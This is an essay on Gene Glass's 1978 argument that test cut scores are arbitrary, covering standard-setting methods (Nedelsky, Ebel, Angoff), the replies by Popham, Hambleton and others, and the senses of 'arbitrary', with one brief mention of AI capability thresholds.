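# Are cut scores arbitrary? Glass's 1978 critique, the replies to it, and AI capability thresholds

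## What a cut score is and how the dispute began

A cut score is the point on a test's score scale that separates two categories, such as pass and fail. The theory test for learner drivers in Britain has two. According to the government's page *Pass mark and test result*, candidates must score at least 43 out of 50 on the multiple-choice part and 44 out of 75 on the hazard-perception part. Someone who scores 42 on the first part and 75 on the second still fails, and has to take the whole test again.

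The 43 is based on an idea of how much a new driver ought to know. That idea is the performance standard, the level of ability that people judge good enough for a purpose. The cut score expresses it as a number. Cizek, in *An NCME Instructional Module on Setting Passing Scores* (1996), takes the distinction from the measurement theorist Michael Kane, who called the performance standard the "conceptual version" of the desired competence and the passing score the "operational version". The difference matters whenever a test changes. If the examiners swapped in fifty harder questions, the performance standard could stay the same, but the cut score would then need to be lower than 43.

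Standard setting is the procedure people use to arrive at a performance standard and its cut score. Typically, a panel of experts in the field recommends a number, and a body with the authority to do so adopts, adjusts or rejects it. The pass mark for American nurses is still set this way. NCSBN (2025), the national council of state nursing boards, described a panel of judges that met in July 2025 to recommend the 2026 standard for registered nurses, and another panel due to meet in September for practical nurses.

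Any cut score will misclassify some people. A false pass is someone who passes without meeting the performance standard, and a false fail is someone who meets it but fails. Raising the cut score reduces false passes but increases false fails. Zieky and Perie, in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, note that it is easy to say which error does more harm for airline pilots, but not in most schools.

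In *Standards and Criteria* (1976), a monograph that became a journal article in 1978, Gene Glass concluded that every known way of choosing a cut score, such as 43 rather than 41 or 45, is arbitrary or rests on arbitrary premises. Other specialists in educational measurement answered that a standard can depend on judgment without being capricious. The same charge now faces AI capability thresholds, the levels of AI ability at which a developer or a rule requires added safeguards, a pause or another response.

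### How "criterion" came to mean a pass mark

The 1978 dispute grew out of a movement called criterion-referenced testing, and part of the trouble was the name. In the early 1960s the psychologist Robert Glaser wanted test scores to do more than rank pupils against each other. He pictured achievement as a continuum from no proficiency to perfect performance, with particular behaviors marking each point. A score would place a pupil on that continuum and so show what the pupil could and could not do. In this sense, a test is criterion-referenced if people interpret its scores by what examinees can do rather than by how they rank.

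That picture doesn't require a pass mark. Glaser had borrowed "criterion" from older psychometrics, where it meant the scale of real behavior that a test should predict. For a questionnaire about vocational interests, the criterion would be the occupations people went into. Glaser told Glass in 1976 that he had meant the word this way.

Glass traces the pass mark to a different source, Robert Mager's 1962 manual *Preparing Instructional Objectives*, which told teachers to state the minimum performance they would accept for every objective. For example, a pupil should solve at least seven simple linear equations in thirty minutes, label at least 40 of the bones on a human skeleton, or spell at least 80 percent of the words called out. W. James Popham, whom both men influenced, then combined their vocabularies. In a much-cited 1969 paper, Popham and T. R. Husek wrote of measuring a person against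 "some criterion, i.e., performance standard". After that, Glass writes, educators and measurement specialists habitually said "setting the criterion" on a test when they meant choosing the cut score. At a 1976 American Educational Research Association symposium on criterion-referenced testing, four of the five papers were essentially mathematical treatments of the cut-score problem.

This history is probably a little too kind to Glaser. In his 1963 paper he wrote about the need to specify minimum levels of performance for the end of a course, in a sentence that Glass quotes and treats as a lapse. Livingston (1980), in *Comments on criterion-referenced testing*, reads the same sentence as one of two ideas present in the paper from the start, absolute standards and the specification of test content in terms of behavior. Later writers differed in how much they stressed each. On that reading,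 Mager and Popham gave more emphasis to something Glaser had already said.

A test built from a well-defined set of tasks can estimate how many of those tasks a pupil could do, and the estimate is useful without any line between masters and nonmasters. According to Lorrie Shepard's *Standard Setting Issues and Methods*, the field accepted this by 1980. Sorting pupils into masters and nonmasters requires a further judgment about how much knowledge is enough. Glass criticized only that judgment. At the urging of people who had read his drafts, he added a warning that his objections did not apply to writing tests around a defined domain of tasks.

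### Mastery learning and minimum competency tests

Two developments made the further judgment hard to avoid in the 1970s. The first was mastery learning, which Benjamin Bloom set out in 1968. He held that, with enough time and the right help, up to 95 percent of students could reach the level that schools had reserved for an A. Teachers using this approach needed to know when a pupil had mastered one unit and could go on to the next, and in practice they relied on the percentage of correct answers. In 1973, Ralph Tyler proposed 85 percent, leaving 15 percent for the lapses everyone makes. IPI, an individualized program, suggested a minimum of 85 percent for each of its more than 400 skill tests.

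Minimum competency tests used cut scores to decide who received a high school diploma, rather than what a child would do next week. States mandated these tests of basic skills, such as reading, arithmetic and filling out a job application, in response to public suspicion that a diploma no longer meant much. In *Minimum Competency Testing*, Ronald Berk (1986) attributes the suspicion to falling scores on college entrance tests, employers' complaints that graduates could not complete an application form, and colleges' need to open remedial reading classes. Florida and Georgia mandated the first programs in 1971. Berk counts 39 states with mandates, most of them in place by 1979. Legislatures or state boards of education, not professional educators, created all of them.

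In 15 of those states, pupils had to pass the test to graduate. Florida's education commissioner estimated that in 1983 about 1,300 seniors, roughly 2 percent, met every requirement except the test and received a certificate instead of a diploma.

The new laws rested on the idea of minimal competence, the supposed lowest level of skill at which a person can still function adequately. Berk points out that occupational licensing in the United States had relied on this idea for more than 200 years, and that by the 1980s it underlay the regulation of over 800 occupations, from physicians to horseshoers. The new laws applied it to nearly every teenager in a state, and sometimes to their teachers. Glass opens with the school board of Stamford, Connecticut, which voted 6 to 2 to make applicants for teaching jobs "demonstrate mastery" of written and spoken English, so someone would have to decide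 what score counted as mastery.

### Three ways of judging a cut score

By then measurement specialists had several procedures for setting cut scores. The three best known all start from an imaginary borderline examinee, whom Zieky and Perie place between the best performer who deserves to fail and the worst performer who deserves to pass. Judges read the test questions and estimate how this person would do on them, and the expected score becomes the cut score.

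Leo Nedelsky's 1954 method works only for multiple-choice questions. For each question, a judge crosses out the wrong answers that a borderline examinee would recognize as wrong, assumes the examinee guesses blindly among the rest, and writes down one divided by the number of options left. With five options and two crossed out, that is 1/3, or about 0.33. In Cizek's example, 50 such questions add up to 16.5, which makes the pass mark 17. Because instructors found this sum a lenient standard, Nedelsky suggested adding about one standard deviation of the guessing score, enough to fail roughly 84 percent of borderline students. In Cizek's example, this adds about 3.3 points and raises the pass mark to 20.

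In Robert Ebel's method (1972), the judges first sort the questions by relevance (essential, important, acceptable or questionable) and by difficulty (easy, medium or hard). For each of the twelve combinations, they then state what percentage of the questions a barely qualified examinee would get right. The cut score is the average of these percentages, weighted by the number of questions in each combination. In Cizek's illustration, five judges each sort 100 questions, making 500 placements. The percentages for these placements total 37,630. Dividing by 500 gives a cut score of 75.26 percent, or 76 questions when rounded up.

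William Angoff's method (1971) dispenses with both the crossing out and the sorting. Each judge states, question by question, the probability that the borderline examinee would answer correctly, and the probabilities add up to the cut score. Shepard gives the simplest possible case: a judge who puts the chance at 80 percent on each of ten questions has set a cut score of 8. With a panel, the judges' totals are averaged out:

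 thirteen judges who rate ten questions, in an example of Cizek's, reach a mean of 73.8 percent, which again makes 8 out of 10. Angoff's main text had described something cruder, a plain yes or no for each question, and mentioned the probabilities only in a footnote. The footnote is the version that caught on, and by 1996 Cizek could call it the most widely used procedure of its kind.

### From the National Assessment to the 1978 journal issue

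Glass came to the subject through the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tests samples of American pupils to find out what the country's children know. Its staff could report what share of an age group had answered an exercise correctly, but Glass says they had struggled for years, "to almost no one's satisfaction", to decide whether that share was good. In one attempt, with the National Council for the Social Studies, nine judges spent three days choosing the national success rate that would satisfy them on each exercise. They made more than 5,000 such judgments, and for about half the exercises they chose "more than 80%". Actual results were generally lower, and Glass asked whether the gap reflected a failing in the schools or only the panel's high hopes.

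Fritz Mosher suggested that the National Assessment look into the standards question, and the Carnegie Corporation paid for the work. It began with a conversation in June 1976 among Glass, Mary Lee Smith, Nancy Burton and Glaser. The monograph took about six months of reading and discussion, and Smith contributed at every stage. Others were already working on the same problem. *Setting Standards*, a paper for a symposium in April 1976, found the distinctions between the rival models fuzzy and called for a single composite plan.

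The monograph has three dates, which can confuse readers who look up the citations. The copy on Glass's site is dated 1976. According to a later reprint, *Standards and Criteria* (1977) came out that December as the tenth in a series of occasional papers. *Performance Standards* (Burton, 2011), a reprint of a companion paper from the same series, names the Evaluation Center at Western Michigan University as the publisher. The *Journal of Educational Measurement* then published Glass's text in 1978, and most of the later literature cites that version.

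Its origin also bears on how widely the argument applies. Shepard, a colleague of Glass's at the University of Colorado, says in a footnote that the grant concerned the interpretation of large-scale assessments, and that Glass widened the inquiry to include minimum competency testing. Teachers' classroom decisions, such as whether a child is ready for the next workbook, were never his main concern, though he did not tell his readers so.

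The journal printed replies in the same issue, including ones by Michael Scriven, Ronald Hambleton, James Block and Popham. All four appear in the monograph. Glass blamed Popham for mixing up Glaser and Mager, and he criticized at length an experiment Block had run on setting mastery levels. Hambleton had co-written one of the statistical papers that Glass thought began in the wrong place, and the monograph's closing section opens with a conversation with Scriven.

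## Glass's argument, premise by premise

Glass never set out his argument in numbered steps. He went through the methods one at a time and made his general claims along the way. Put in order, they are:

1. Every known method of setting a cut score contains a choice that nobody has defended.
2. Minimal competence, the idea behind the question-by-question methods, has no basis in psychology.
3. Judges who try to specify minimal competence anyway disagree with each other, and different methods give different cut scores.
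4. The choice has large consequences for the people who take the test and for the institutions that deal with the results.
5. There are less arbitrary ways to use test data.

Conclusion: where those other uses will serve, people should not set standards.

Premise 2 is partly logical and partly psychological. Premises 3 and 4 are empirical, so evidence that panels agree, or that moving a cut score barely changes who passes, would count against them. Premise 5 is a comparison, and whether it holds depends on what the test is for.

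Premise 1 also mixes logic with an empirical claim. Logically, a table of scores does not contain the answer to how much is enough. But "every known method" covers only the methods that existed in 1976, and Glass vouched for the claim only "to my knowledge", so a new method could in principle have proved him wrong. In 1980 Shepard made the stronger claim that the trouble lies in the problem itself, not in immature technology. She compared people who expect more research to produce a nonarbitrary method to alchemists.

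### The undefended choice in each method

California's High School Proficiency Examination let pupils over 16 leave school early. The state set the pass mark at the 50th percentile of graduating seniors, the score that half of them would beat. The test questions don't determine that number, so someone had to decide that seniors were the right comparison and that the middle senior, rather than the one at the 30th percentile, knew enough to leave. Arizona's rule for potential graduates also depended on other students' performance. It required a "grade equivalent" of 9.0 on a reading test, which is by definition the median score of ninth-graders in September, although the term sounds like a description of how well someone reads.

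Glass called this a "mild embarrassment" for advocates of criterion-referenced testing, who had built their case by attacking tests that ranked pupils. *Setting Standards* had already criticized people in 1976 for confusing performance standards with cut-offs chosen to pass a fixed share of candidates. Glass himself trusted comparisons more than absolute judgments, and Shepard reports that he thought the California percentile appropriate. Hambleton and two colleagues did not think it appropriate, because it made one pupil's result depend on how others had done.

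Shepard defended the choice of the 50th percentile. The seniors were a representative sample, so the pass mark did not depend on who happened to sit the test that day. If judges had worked from the questions alone, they might have chosen a score that turned out to be at the 75th percentile. That would have defeated the legislature's purpose, which was to let pupils who knew the essentials leave early. A score at the 15th percentile would have raised fears that the state was letting pupils out without enough schooling. This is a good defense of choosing a percentile openly, but it doesn't justify 50 in particular, because the purpose of the test rules out 15 and 75 but not 45 or 55.

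Glass called a cruder method "counting backwards from 100%". A teacher writes an objective, feels that every pupil should meet it, and then subtracts something from 100 percent to allow for mistakes. Tyler subtracted 15 percent. Others subtracted 5 percent, or 20 percent or more, and nobody explained the difference. The amount can matter a lot because scores on a test of basic material tend to bunch near the top. In Glass's hypothetical case, 10 percent of pupils reach a cut score of 95 percent, but half of all pupils reach a cut score of 90 percent.

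Some psychometricians tried to give this habit a stronger basis by assuming that mastery is all or nothing, so that a true master's wrong answers are only measurement errors. Shepard finds this assumption plausible for very small skills, such as single-digit addition, but for little else. Even for those skills, someone has to decide how much error to allow.

Glass also had data showing that scores can vary widely between questions that fit the same narrow objective. One objective on the Stanford Reading Test was to recognize the sound spelled "ir". When the proctor read out "firm", 56 percent of second-graders in the norm sample picked it over "form" and "farm". When the word was "girl", 88 percent picked it over "goal" and "grill". In New Jersey, seventh-graders averaged 86 percent on addition problems printed vertically and 46 percent on problems printed horizontally. A requirement of "eight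 out of ten" would therefore be hard to meet with one set of questions and easy with another. This is strong evidence against Mager's kind of standard, which a teacher writes before the questions exist. It has much less force against Nedelsky, Ebel and Angoff, whose judges look at every question.

A tester can also base a pass mark on an earlier pass/fail decision. Suppose a licensing board has already certified some realtors and turned others away. The tester gives both groups a new test and puts the cut score where it best separates them. Glass knew of hardly anyone who did this, though the idea was obvious, and he saw two problems with it. The new test and the board's exam will not rank people identically, so some licensed realtors will fail at any reasonable cut score, and someone has to decide how many such failures are tolerable. The board also had to set its own pass mark. If it had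 a sound method, the tester could apply that method directly to the new test. If it had none, the tester has copied an arbitrary number. Glass makes the same point in the monograph's epigraph, adapted from the rhyme about fleas, in which big criteria have little criteria on their backs, and so on ad infinitum.

Glass found little in such boards' methods to copy. Civil service examiners ranked the candidates and hired from the top until the jobs were filled. Written driving tests usually had a pass mark of around 90 percent, and he saw "scant reason" to think the roads would be less safe if states doubled or tripled the number of errors allowed. Pass marks for barbers, dentists and physicians, he wrote, depended almost exclusively on the supply and demand for labor.

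Glass gives no data for any of this, and "almost exclusively" is probably too strong, but Shepard collected cases that fit his claim. Georgia set a deliberately low pass mark for new teachers and then, to be safe, lowered it by three standard errors of measurement (a standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a score). Even so, too few candidates passed to meet demand during a teacher shortage, so officials replaced the standard with one that gave them closer to the number of teachers they wanted. The committee for the landscape architects' licensing exam switched from Angoff's method to Nedelsky's because the state boards expected more people to pass.

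In the methods that ask judges to imagine a borderline examinee, the undefended choice is who that person is. Glass doubted that anyone fits Nedelsky's description of the borderline student, since real people reach the same total by very different routes. Nedelsky also left the examiners a number to pick, because the one standard deviation he suggested adding was only a starting point. His pass mark is

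M + kσ,

where M is the borderline student's expected score, σ is the standard deviation of that score, and the examiners choose k. The share of borderline students who fail runs from about 16 percent at k = −1 to 98 percent at k = 2. Nedelsky recommended a value between 0.5 and 1.5. He admitted that k brought in "flexibility and ambiguity", and he asked examiners to agree on it before they saw any students' scores.

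The Ebel and Angoff methods have no k, but their judges still write down percentages or probabilities for an imaginary person. If one judge writes 0.7 and another 0.8, there is no real person to check them against. Shepard prefers Angoff's method partly because it is so simple that judges notice they are "pulling the probabilities from thin air", whereas a more elaborate formula might give them a false sense of precision.

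If Glass's argument was only a survey of methods, it might not apply to a later one. In 1977 Zieky and Livingston proposed that teachers name pupils who had clearly mastered the material and pupils who clearly had not, using evidence other than the test. The cut score is set where the two groups' score distributions cross, which minimizes the number of misclassified pupils. Shepard shows that the crossing point depends on how strict the teachers are, so the method still involves choosing a boundary, not just finding one. If teachers count doubtful pupils as nonmasters, the nonmasters' scores spread upward and the cut score rises. On an eleventh-grade mathematics test in New Jersey, the two groups' scores overlapped so much that the statistical procedure produced a cut score that every pupil passed.

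### Why an outcome curve has to bend

In 1972, James Block made the most ambitious attempt to set cut scores without judgment, adapting Bormuth's work on how readable a textbook passage ought to be. In theory, a researcher teaches many equivalent groups of pupils, one until it scores 10 percent on the test, the next until it scores 15 percent, and so on up to 100. The researcher then measures all the groups on an outcome that people value, such as later recall, performance on a new task, or even income at 40. The cut score is the level of mastery at which that outcome is highest.

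Glass pointed out that this works only if the curve eventually turns down. If pupils who know more always do better on the later task, even by a little, the curve peaks at its right-hand end and the method gives a pass mark of 100 percent, which no class could meet and which could be chosen without an experiment. He expected curves to keep rising whenever the test and the outcome both measured cognitive performance. Shepard also found it hard to imagine a cognitive task that people would do worse on after learning more of the groundwork.

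Block's own data came from 91 eighth-graders learning matrix algebra, whom he divided almost equally into five groups. The control group studied the lesson and took the test. Pupils in the other four groups studied and reviewed until they could answer 65, 75, 85 or 95 percent of the mastery test. Everyone then took a separate 20-question achievement test and filled in a scale of attitudes toward algebra. The 95 percent group had the best achievement, and the 85 percent group had the best attitude. Block concluded that he could have set a mastery standard if he had a model relating achievement and attitude.

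Glass did not find the bend in the attitude curve convincing. He was probably right to be wary, because each group had about 18 pupils, so a dip between neighboring levels could easily be chance. Shepard says that Block's curves were flatter than the gradual ones she drew to represent realistic data.

A clear bend would not have solved the problem anyway. Achievement peaked at one level and attitude at another, so someone has to decide how much of one is worth giving up for the other. The quantity to maximize is a × achievement + b × attitude, and the experiment supplies no values for a and b. Some invented scores show how much depends on them:

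| Mastery level | Achievement | Attitude | Total, equal weights | Total, achievement counted twice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75% | 60 | 60 | 120 | 180 |
| 85% | 70 | 62 | 132 | 202 |
| 95% | 76 | 54 | 130 | 206 |

With equal weights the best level is 85 percent, and if achievement counts twice as much as attitude it is 95. Moving from 85 to 95 gains 6 points of achievement and loses 8 of attitude, so 95 is better than 85 when the achievement weight a is more than 4/3 of the attitude weight b. Whether a should be that large depends on what schools are for. Testing more pupils and using a better attitude scale would make the scores more accurate, but wouldn't determine how to weight them.

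The problem gets worse with more outcomes. In a dissertation on mastery learning, D'Albro looked for the criterion that would give the best achievement in a greenhouse management course with the least study time and the best attitudes. Unless one criterion is best on all three outcomes, choosing one requires two value judgments instead of one: how much achievement to give up for less study time, and how much to give up for better attitudes.

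Statisticians who chose cut scores by minimizing the total harm from false passes and false fails had the same difficulty, because someone had to judge how bad each kind of error was. In the monograph, Glass asks them rhetorically what good it does to fine-tune a test around a cut score if the underlying decision to pass 30 percent of people or 80 percent is "judgmental, capricious, and essentially unexamined". The phrase now circulates without this context. *Module 18 Standard setting I Traditional Methods* (2025), for example, quotes it as Glass's description of the decision process in standard setting.

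Glass allowed that one kind of curve could yield a standard without turning down. Suppose the valued outcome rises steadily with the test score and then abruptly stops rising at a score C. Teaching beyond C gains nothing, so C is a sensible place to stop, and Glass called the argument for it persuasive. Because the corner is sharp, people who disagree about the value of teaching time can still agree on where to stop. If each extra point on the test adds s units of outcome before C and none after it, C is the best stopping place for anyone who values the teaching time needed for one more point at between zero and s units. On a curve that flattens gradually, any change in that value moves the best stopping place.

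Here premise 1 depends on the factual claim that curves with sharp corners are rare. Glass offers one experiment in support but relies mostly on his expectation that the claim is true. Shepard shared that expectation, though she thought a sudden step was more plausible than a downturn.

Two colleagues gave Glass possible exceptions. Glaser told him that children aged six to eight can reach about 70 percent accuracy in single-digit addition and then improve only as they get older. The statistician John Tukey told him that telephone operators never get above 98 percent, however intensively they are trained. Glass asked whether these could be natural cut scores but said only that the implications were "complex and unclear". He could have given a firmer answer, because a ceiling shows when more training is pointless, but not whether performance at the ceiling is good enough. Seventy percent may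 be the best a seven-year-old can do at addition and still be too low for giving change in a shop.

Corners might also turn up in a learning hierarchy, a set of skills in which each depends on the one before. If pupils below a certain level in fractions nearly always fail at algebra, there is some reason to make that level the cut score for fractions. Burton's companion paper cites R. T. White's 1973 review of work on learning hierarchies, which Glass did not cite. Shepard said that attempts to demonstrate such hierarchies had had very little success, and she thought the hierarchies were unlikely to settle cut scores even within a single school subject.

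### Minimal competence, and judges who disagree

The logical part of premise 2 is that "minimal" implies a lowest adequate level, and a skill that runs continuously from absent to excellent need not have one. Glass compared the idea to the "minimal lethal dose", which toxicology had discarded, and asked how slowly a person could type and still work as a secretary. The empirical part is that nobody had found such a level for any real role. If someone named a reading score below which no one could succeed as a parent, he argued, others could point to many successful parents who read worse. He also rejected the idea that minimum levels make sense for job training but not for education, and made the same argument about electricians.

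An exception like this refutes the claim that nobody below the cut score can manage, but not the weaker claim that most people below it do badly, which may be all an examiner needs. Glass anticipated this reply and answered that deciding what rate of exceptions to tolerate would then be the arbitrary judgment, which returns the argument to premise 1.

He also compared minimal competence to a cure in psychotherapy. Therapists had never satisfactorily explained when a client is cured, and he guessed that 99 percent of therapies end for other reasons, such as a new job, a divorce, lack of money or boredom with the therapist. Tukey supplied another comparison: "Life is like a Double-crostic; we can do far more than we know." The solver may know only half a dozen of the fifty or sixty words at first but eventually gets them all, because each answer gives clues to the others. It would be foolish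 to set a minimum number of words that a solver must know at the start. This objection seems different from the one about continua. Even if competence did have a sharp lower limit, a test of separate pieces of knowledge could miss it, because people use other knowledge to make up for gaps.

Glass's argument also depends on the premise that judges disagree about cut scores. A choice without any deep justification can do little harm if everyone makes it the same way, as with the side of the road people drive on. In 1976 there was little evidence for this premise. Glass admitted that researchers had reported few results on whether judges were consistent, and he relied on one study, by Andrew and Hecht, in which the same eight judges reached very different pass marks for one exam by Ebel's method and by Nedelsky's. By 1980, Shepard could cite several more studies.

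### What happened in Florida

Glass used one real case to show the size of the consequences. In the summer of 1975, a large Florida school district reconsidered its definition of "mentally retarded", the official term at the time. The district was putting about 10 percent of its pupils in that category based only on an IQ below 75. It switched to the definition of the American Association for Mental Deficiency, which required a pupil to fall below cut-offs on several measures at once.

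Few pupils fall below both lines. If two unrelated measures each pick out 10 percent of pupils, only 1 percent will be below both, and the share stays small even when the measures are moderately correlated. In September the pupils from the special classes moved into regular classrooms, where teachers had no training or materials for them. After a chaotic month the administrators brought back the old definition.

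Glass told the story to show how much disruption an arbitrary decision can cause. It does show that, but it is weak evidence for avoiding standards, because the IQ cut-off was also arbitrary and the district restored it to end the chaos. The damage came from a large change whose effects nobody had estimated. Glass thought the district should have planned to go from 10 percent to 8 or 7, either by lowering the IQ cut-off slightly or by asking special education teachers which pupils were ready to move, and then watched how the schools coped. That advice fits this explanation of the damage better than it fits his conclusion, because a district could follow it and keep a cut score indefinitely.

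### What Glass did not claim

Glass granted that licensing and hiring tests usually correlate with outcomes that matter, and noted that the law required them to under *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* But he objected to dividing the scores into "competent" and "incompetent". The two positions are compatible. If the chance of doing a job well rises smoothly from 20 percent among the lowest scorers to 90 percent among the highest, scores are informative across the whole scale, but no score stands out as the place to draw a line.

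He also denied that arbitrariness alone is enough reason to reject cut scores. "Arbitrariness is no bogeyman," he wrote, arguing that people should not shrink from a necessary task because it involves arbitrary decisions. His argument therefore needs premise 5, because someone could accept that every cut score rests on an undefended choice, that judges disagree and that the result has serious consequences, and still set one if the task is necessary and nothing less arbitrary would work.

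Glass thought that educators could instead ask whether performance had gone up or down. In one place he wrote only that having no standard "may be" safer and better than having an arbitrary one, but a few paragraphs later he called setting performance standards by known methods "a waste of time or worse". The weaker claim is easier to defend, because a licensing board has to accept or reject each applicant, and it can't tell from a rise in the average score which applicants to license. Glass offered no advice for such a board, though he called professional licensing and school accreditation "capricious and authoritarian".

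## Judgmental or capricious: two meanings of arbitrary

Most of Glass's critics agreed with him that every cut score depends on somebody's judgment, but they didn't think this was a serious objection. "Arbitrary" can mean that a person has to decide a question because nothing else will settle it, or that a person decided it on a whim. Hunter (1999), in *Defining Educational Standards and Determining Their Reasonableness*, a study of school standards in Saskatchewan, gives the two senses as "determinable by a judge or tribunal" and "selected at random and without reason". The critics replied that Glass's premises show that cut scores are arbitrary in the first sense but don't prove that they are arbitrary in the second.

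Shepard credits this reply to Popham and reports that it was the most widely adopted. By 1980, she says, everyone writing in the field accepted that the methods were judgmental, so the debate was about which meaning of "arbitrary" applied.

### Popham, Hambleton and Block

Popham stressed what goes into the decision. In a passage from 1978 that Hunter quotes, he describes standard setters who have decent supporting data, hear from a wide range of the people concerned, and work systematically through both the test results and the judgments. Standard setting of this kind, he wrote, "is not capriciously arbitrary". (Hunter gives the page as 169, while Glass's article in the journal runs past page 250, so Popham probably wrote this in a book of the same year and not in his reply.)

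This is a claim about what standard setters can do, so Glass could have accepted it and still pointed out that they rarely did it. For example, in a 1971 paper that Glass quotes, J. A. Emrick conceded that IPI's 85 percent minimum had "intuitive appeal" but no convenient justification in theory or data.

According to Robert Linn (2003), in *Performance Standards: Utility for Different Uses of Assessments*, Hambleton and Popham both answered in 1978 that people set standards by judgment but need not do so capriciously. Hambleton (1999) expanded on this answer in *Setting Performance Standards on Educational Assessments and Criteria for Evaluating the Process*. He wrote that every method involves judgment, as do the choices of how many panelists to invite and what feedback to give them. But educators also use judgment to write a curriculum, choose textbooks and match teaching methods to pupils,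 so he saw no reason to disparage standards for it. He cared about who makes the judgments and under what conditions. A panel is bad, for example, if its organizers picked people because they lived near the meeting site, demanded a place or knew the coordinator.

The comparison with textbooks is a fair answer to the objection that judgment is itself a defect, but a weaker answer to Glass, who objected to judgments that look like measurements. He called Mager's performance standards "pseudo-quantification", the application of numbers to a question that wasn't ready to be quantified. A school that uses a cut score may tell a pupil that she is 2 points short of competence, whereas choosing an algebra textbook, even the wrong one, involves no such claim.

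Hunter compares standard setting to deciding whether a newborn is ready to leave the hospital, since both require judgment. But a doctor can examine the baby, while a standard-setting panel decides in advance about people it will never meet. Livingston and Zieky, whom Hunter quotes, consider deciding in advance an advantage. They wrote that nobody can determine a standard objectively, but that once it exists, examiners can apply it objectively, so every examinee faces the same judgments. This protects examinees from favoritism but not from a badly chosen cut score, which examiners can apply as evenly as a good one.

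Block's position is less clear. Cizek cites him with Popham for the view that standard setting was not an arbitrary process, or at least not a capricious one. Block probably held the second, weaker view, because Shepard lists Block's 1978 reply among the works that acknowledge the methods are judgmental. In 1972, Block had still hoped to find a mastery level by experiment.

### Three faults in one phrase

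Glass partly invited this reply by calling the choice of a pass rate "judgmental, capricious, and essentially unexamined", which made three different faults sound like one. "Judgmental" means that the decision depends on judgment, "capricious" means that it lacks reasons, and "unexamined" means that nobody has checked whether it was any good.

A cut score can have one of these faults without the others. Suppose a panel for a nursing exam spends two days on the questions and writes down its reasons, which outside reviewers then examine. The resulting score is judgmental, but neither capricious nor unexamined. If a school keeps a pass mark that a careful committee chose twenty years ago, for a test that has since changed, the mark is unexamined but not capricious. A score can also be capricious despite being examined, as when a board holds a long hearing on a number its chairman picked for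 no reason, then keeps it out of politeness.

The remedies differ too. A number that nobody has examined needs a review, and a capricious choice needs reasons, which may support a different number. But a cut score will always be judgmental. Meskauskas and Norcini (1981) wrote that standard setters cannot escape judgment, least of all through methodology. They thought that people could instead remove irrelevant influences, making the judgments systematic and therefore reproducible. This is worth doing, but reproducible judgments can still lack reasons. For example, an examiner who requires two-thirds correct on every test, whatever its content, sets the same standard each time without having a reason for it.

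### Four things the charge can mean

Two meanings are too few to sort out Glass's examples. Someone who calls a cut score arbitrary could be making any of these complaints:

- It is judgmental. It depends on someone's considered judgment, because data and logic alone don't give an answer.
- It is underdetermined. The reasons rule out most options but leave several that are equally defensible.
- It is capricious. Someone chose it without reasons, or without regard to evidence and consequences.
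- It lacks standing. Whoever imposed it had no right, from law, office or consent, to decide for the people it binds.

If "arbitrary" only means judgmental, the word applies to everything in the field, including Glass's own proposal to watch whether scores rise or fall. He admitted that people who do this must still decide how large a fall to tolerate before they act. Yet he wrote that "less arbitrariness is safer", which makes little sense if every option is judgmental. He must have meant something that comes in degrees, such as how many options the reasons leave open, or how little attention people paid to the consequences.

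Capriciousness is a feature of how someone answers a question, so a question can be underdetermined without the answer being capricious. Hambleton says that state assessments often use 15 to 20 panelists, to provide diversity and a stable result. He calls the composition of a panel "arbitrary" but expects the agency to show that it thought about the matter and had a rationale. His reasons rule out a panel of two but give no basis for choosing between 17 members and 18. An agency that settles on 18 has made an underdetermined choice without being capricious. Someone can also be capricious about a question that has one right answer, by guessing. How people should choose within a defensible range is a separate problem.

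Lawyers use "arbitrary" mainly to mean capricious. *Arbitrary*, Lehman and Phelps's entry in a legal reference work, defines an arbitrary decision as one that comes from personal will instead of reason or judgment, without regard for the facts. On that definition, a considered judgment is the opposite of an arbitrary decision, which is a stronger form of Popham's point. A useful test for capriciousness is whether the number would have changed if the relevant facts had been different.

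Eignor's 1979 dissertation, *Psychometric and methodological contributions to criterion-referenced testing technology*, which Hambleton supervised, describes two cases that fail this test. Florida used the customary pass mark of 70 percent for both the reading and the mathematics parts of its competency test. Ten percent of pupils failed reading and 38 percent failed mathematics. Because nobody had considered how difficult the questions were, the state could not tell whether its pupils were worse at mathematics or the mathematics test was harder, yet it was spending heavily on remedial mathematics. New York used a pass mark of 65 for its Regents exams every year, although the physics exams varied in difficulty, so a pupil could fail one and pass another with the same knowledge. The Board of Regents often adjusted the scores on the harder exams, but this only partly solved the problem.

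People on Popham's side of the argument knew that real cut scores could be capricious. Eignor conceded "a degree of arbitrariness" in each method that relies on judging the questions, and advised using these methods cautiously. Hambleton was more confident by 1999, when he wrote that most districts, states and credentialing agencies had set defensible standards.

Having the authority to set a cut score is different from having good reasons for it. A legislature may have the right to set the pass mark for a diploma and still pick a silly number, and a measurement specialist with excellent reasons for a number may have no right to impose it. Normal practice separates the two, since the panel of experts only recommends a cut score. Lehman and Phelps note that "arbitrary" can also mean "tyrannical or despotic", and Glass seems to have had something like this in mind when he called licensing and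 accreditation "capricious and authoritarian".

In *Cut scores and democracy*, the education historian Sherman Dorn raises a related objection to defending cut scores, whatever their technical merits, as a way to push schools to improve. He argues that if the pressure matters more than the basis for it, experts are reforming a public institution by deception. He finds this defense in Popham's and Scriven's 1978 replies, though he isn't sure his summary is fair to them. It may be unfair to Popham, who wanted wide input from the people concerned.

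### Three of Glass's examples

Glass was "literally dumbfounded" by how casually some measurement specialists chose their standards. One always required correct answers to two-thirds of the questions because he was a sort of "liberal guy". Another held learners to 70 percent, and a third to 90, with an air of tough-mindedness. None of them considered how hard the questions would be. The table applies the four complaints to the two-thirds standard and to two of Glass's other examples.

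| Example | Judgmental? | Underdetermined? | Capricious? | Lacking standing? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-thirds correct on every test | Barely | Impossible to tell | Yes | No sign of it |
| 80 percent of words spelled correctly | Yes | Not until someone lists the words | If a teacher uses it as written | No sign of it |
| Errors allowed on a written driving test | Yes | Probably, within limits | Not shown | No |

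The liberal guy is the clearest case of capriciousness. He has a reason of sorts, but it concerns his temperament rather than the test. Suppose a competent pupil has a 90 percent chance of getting each of thirty easy questions right. She will almost certainly reach the 20 correct answers he requires. If the questions are so hard that her chance on each is 50 percent, she will reach 20 only about one time in twenty, although she knows just as much as before. His rule is hardly judgmental, because a considered judgment would involve looking at the questions. There may have been good reasons to require 24 or 25 on the easy test, but he never looked for them.

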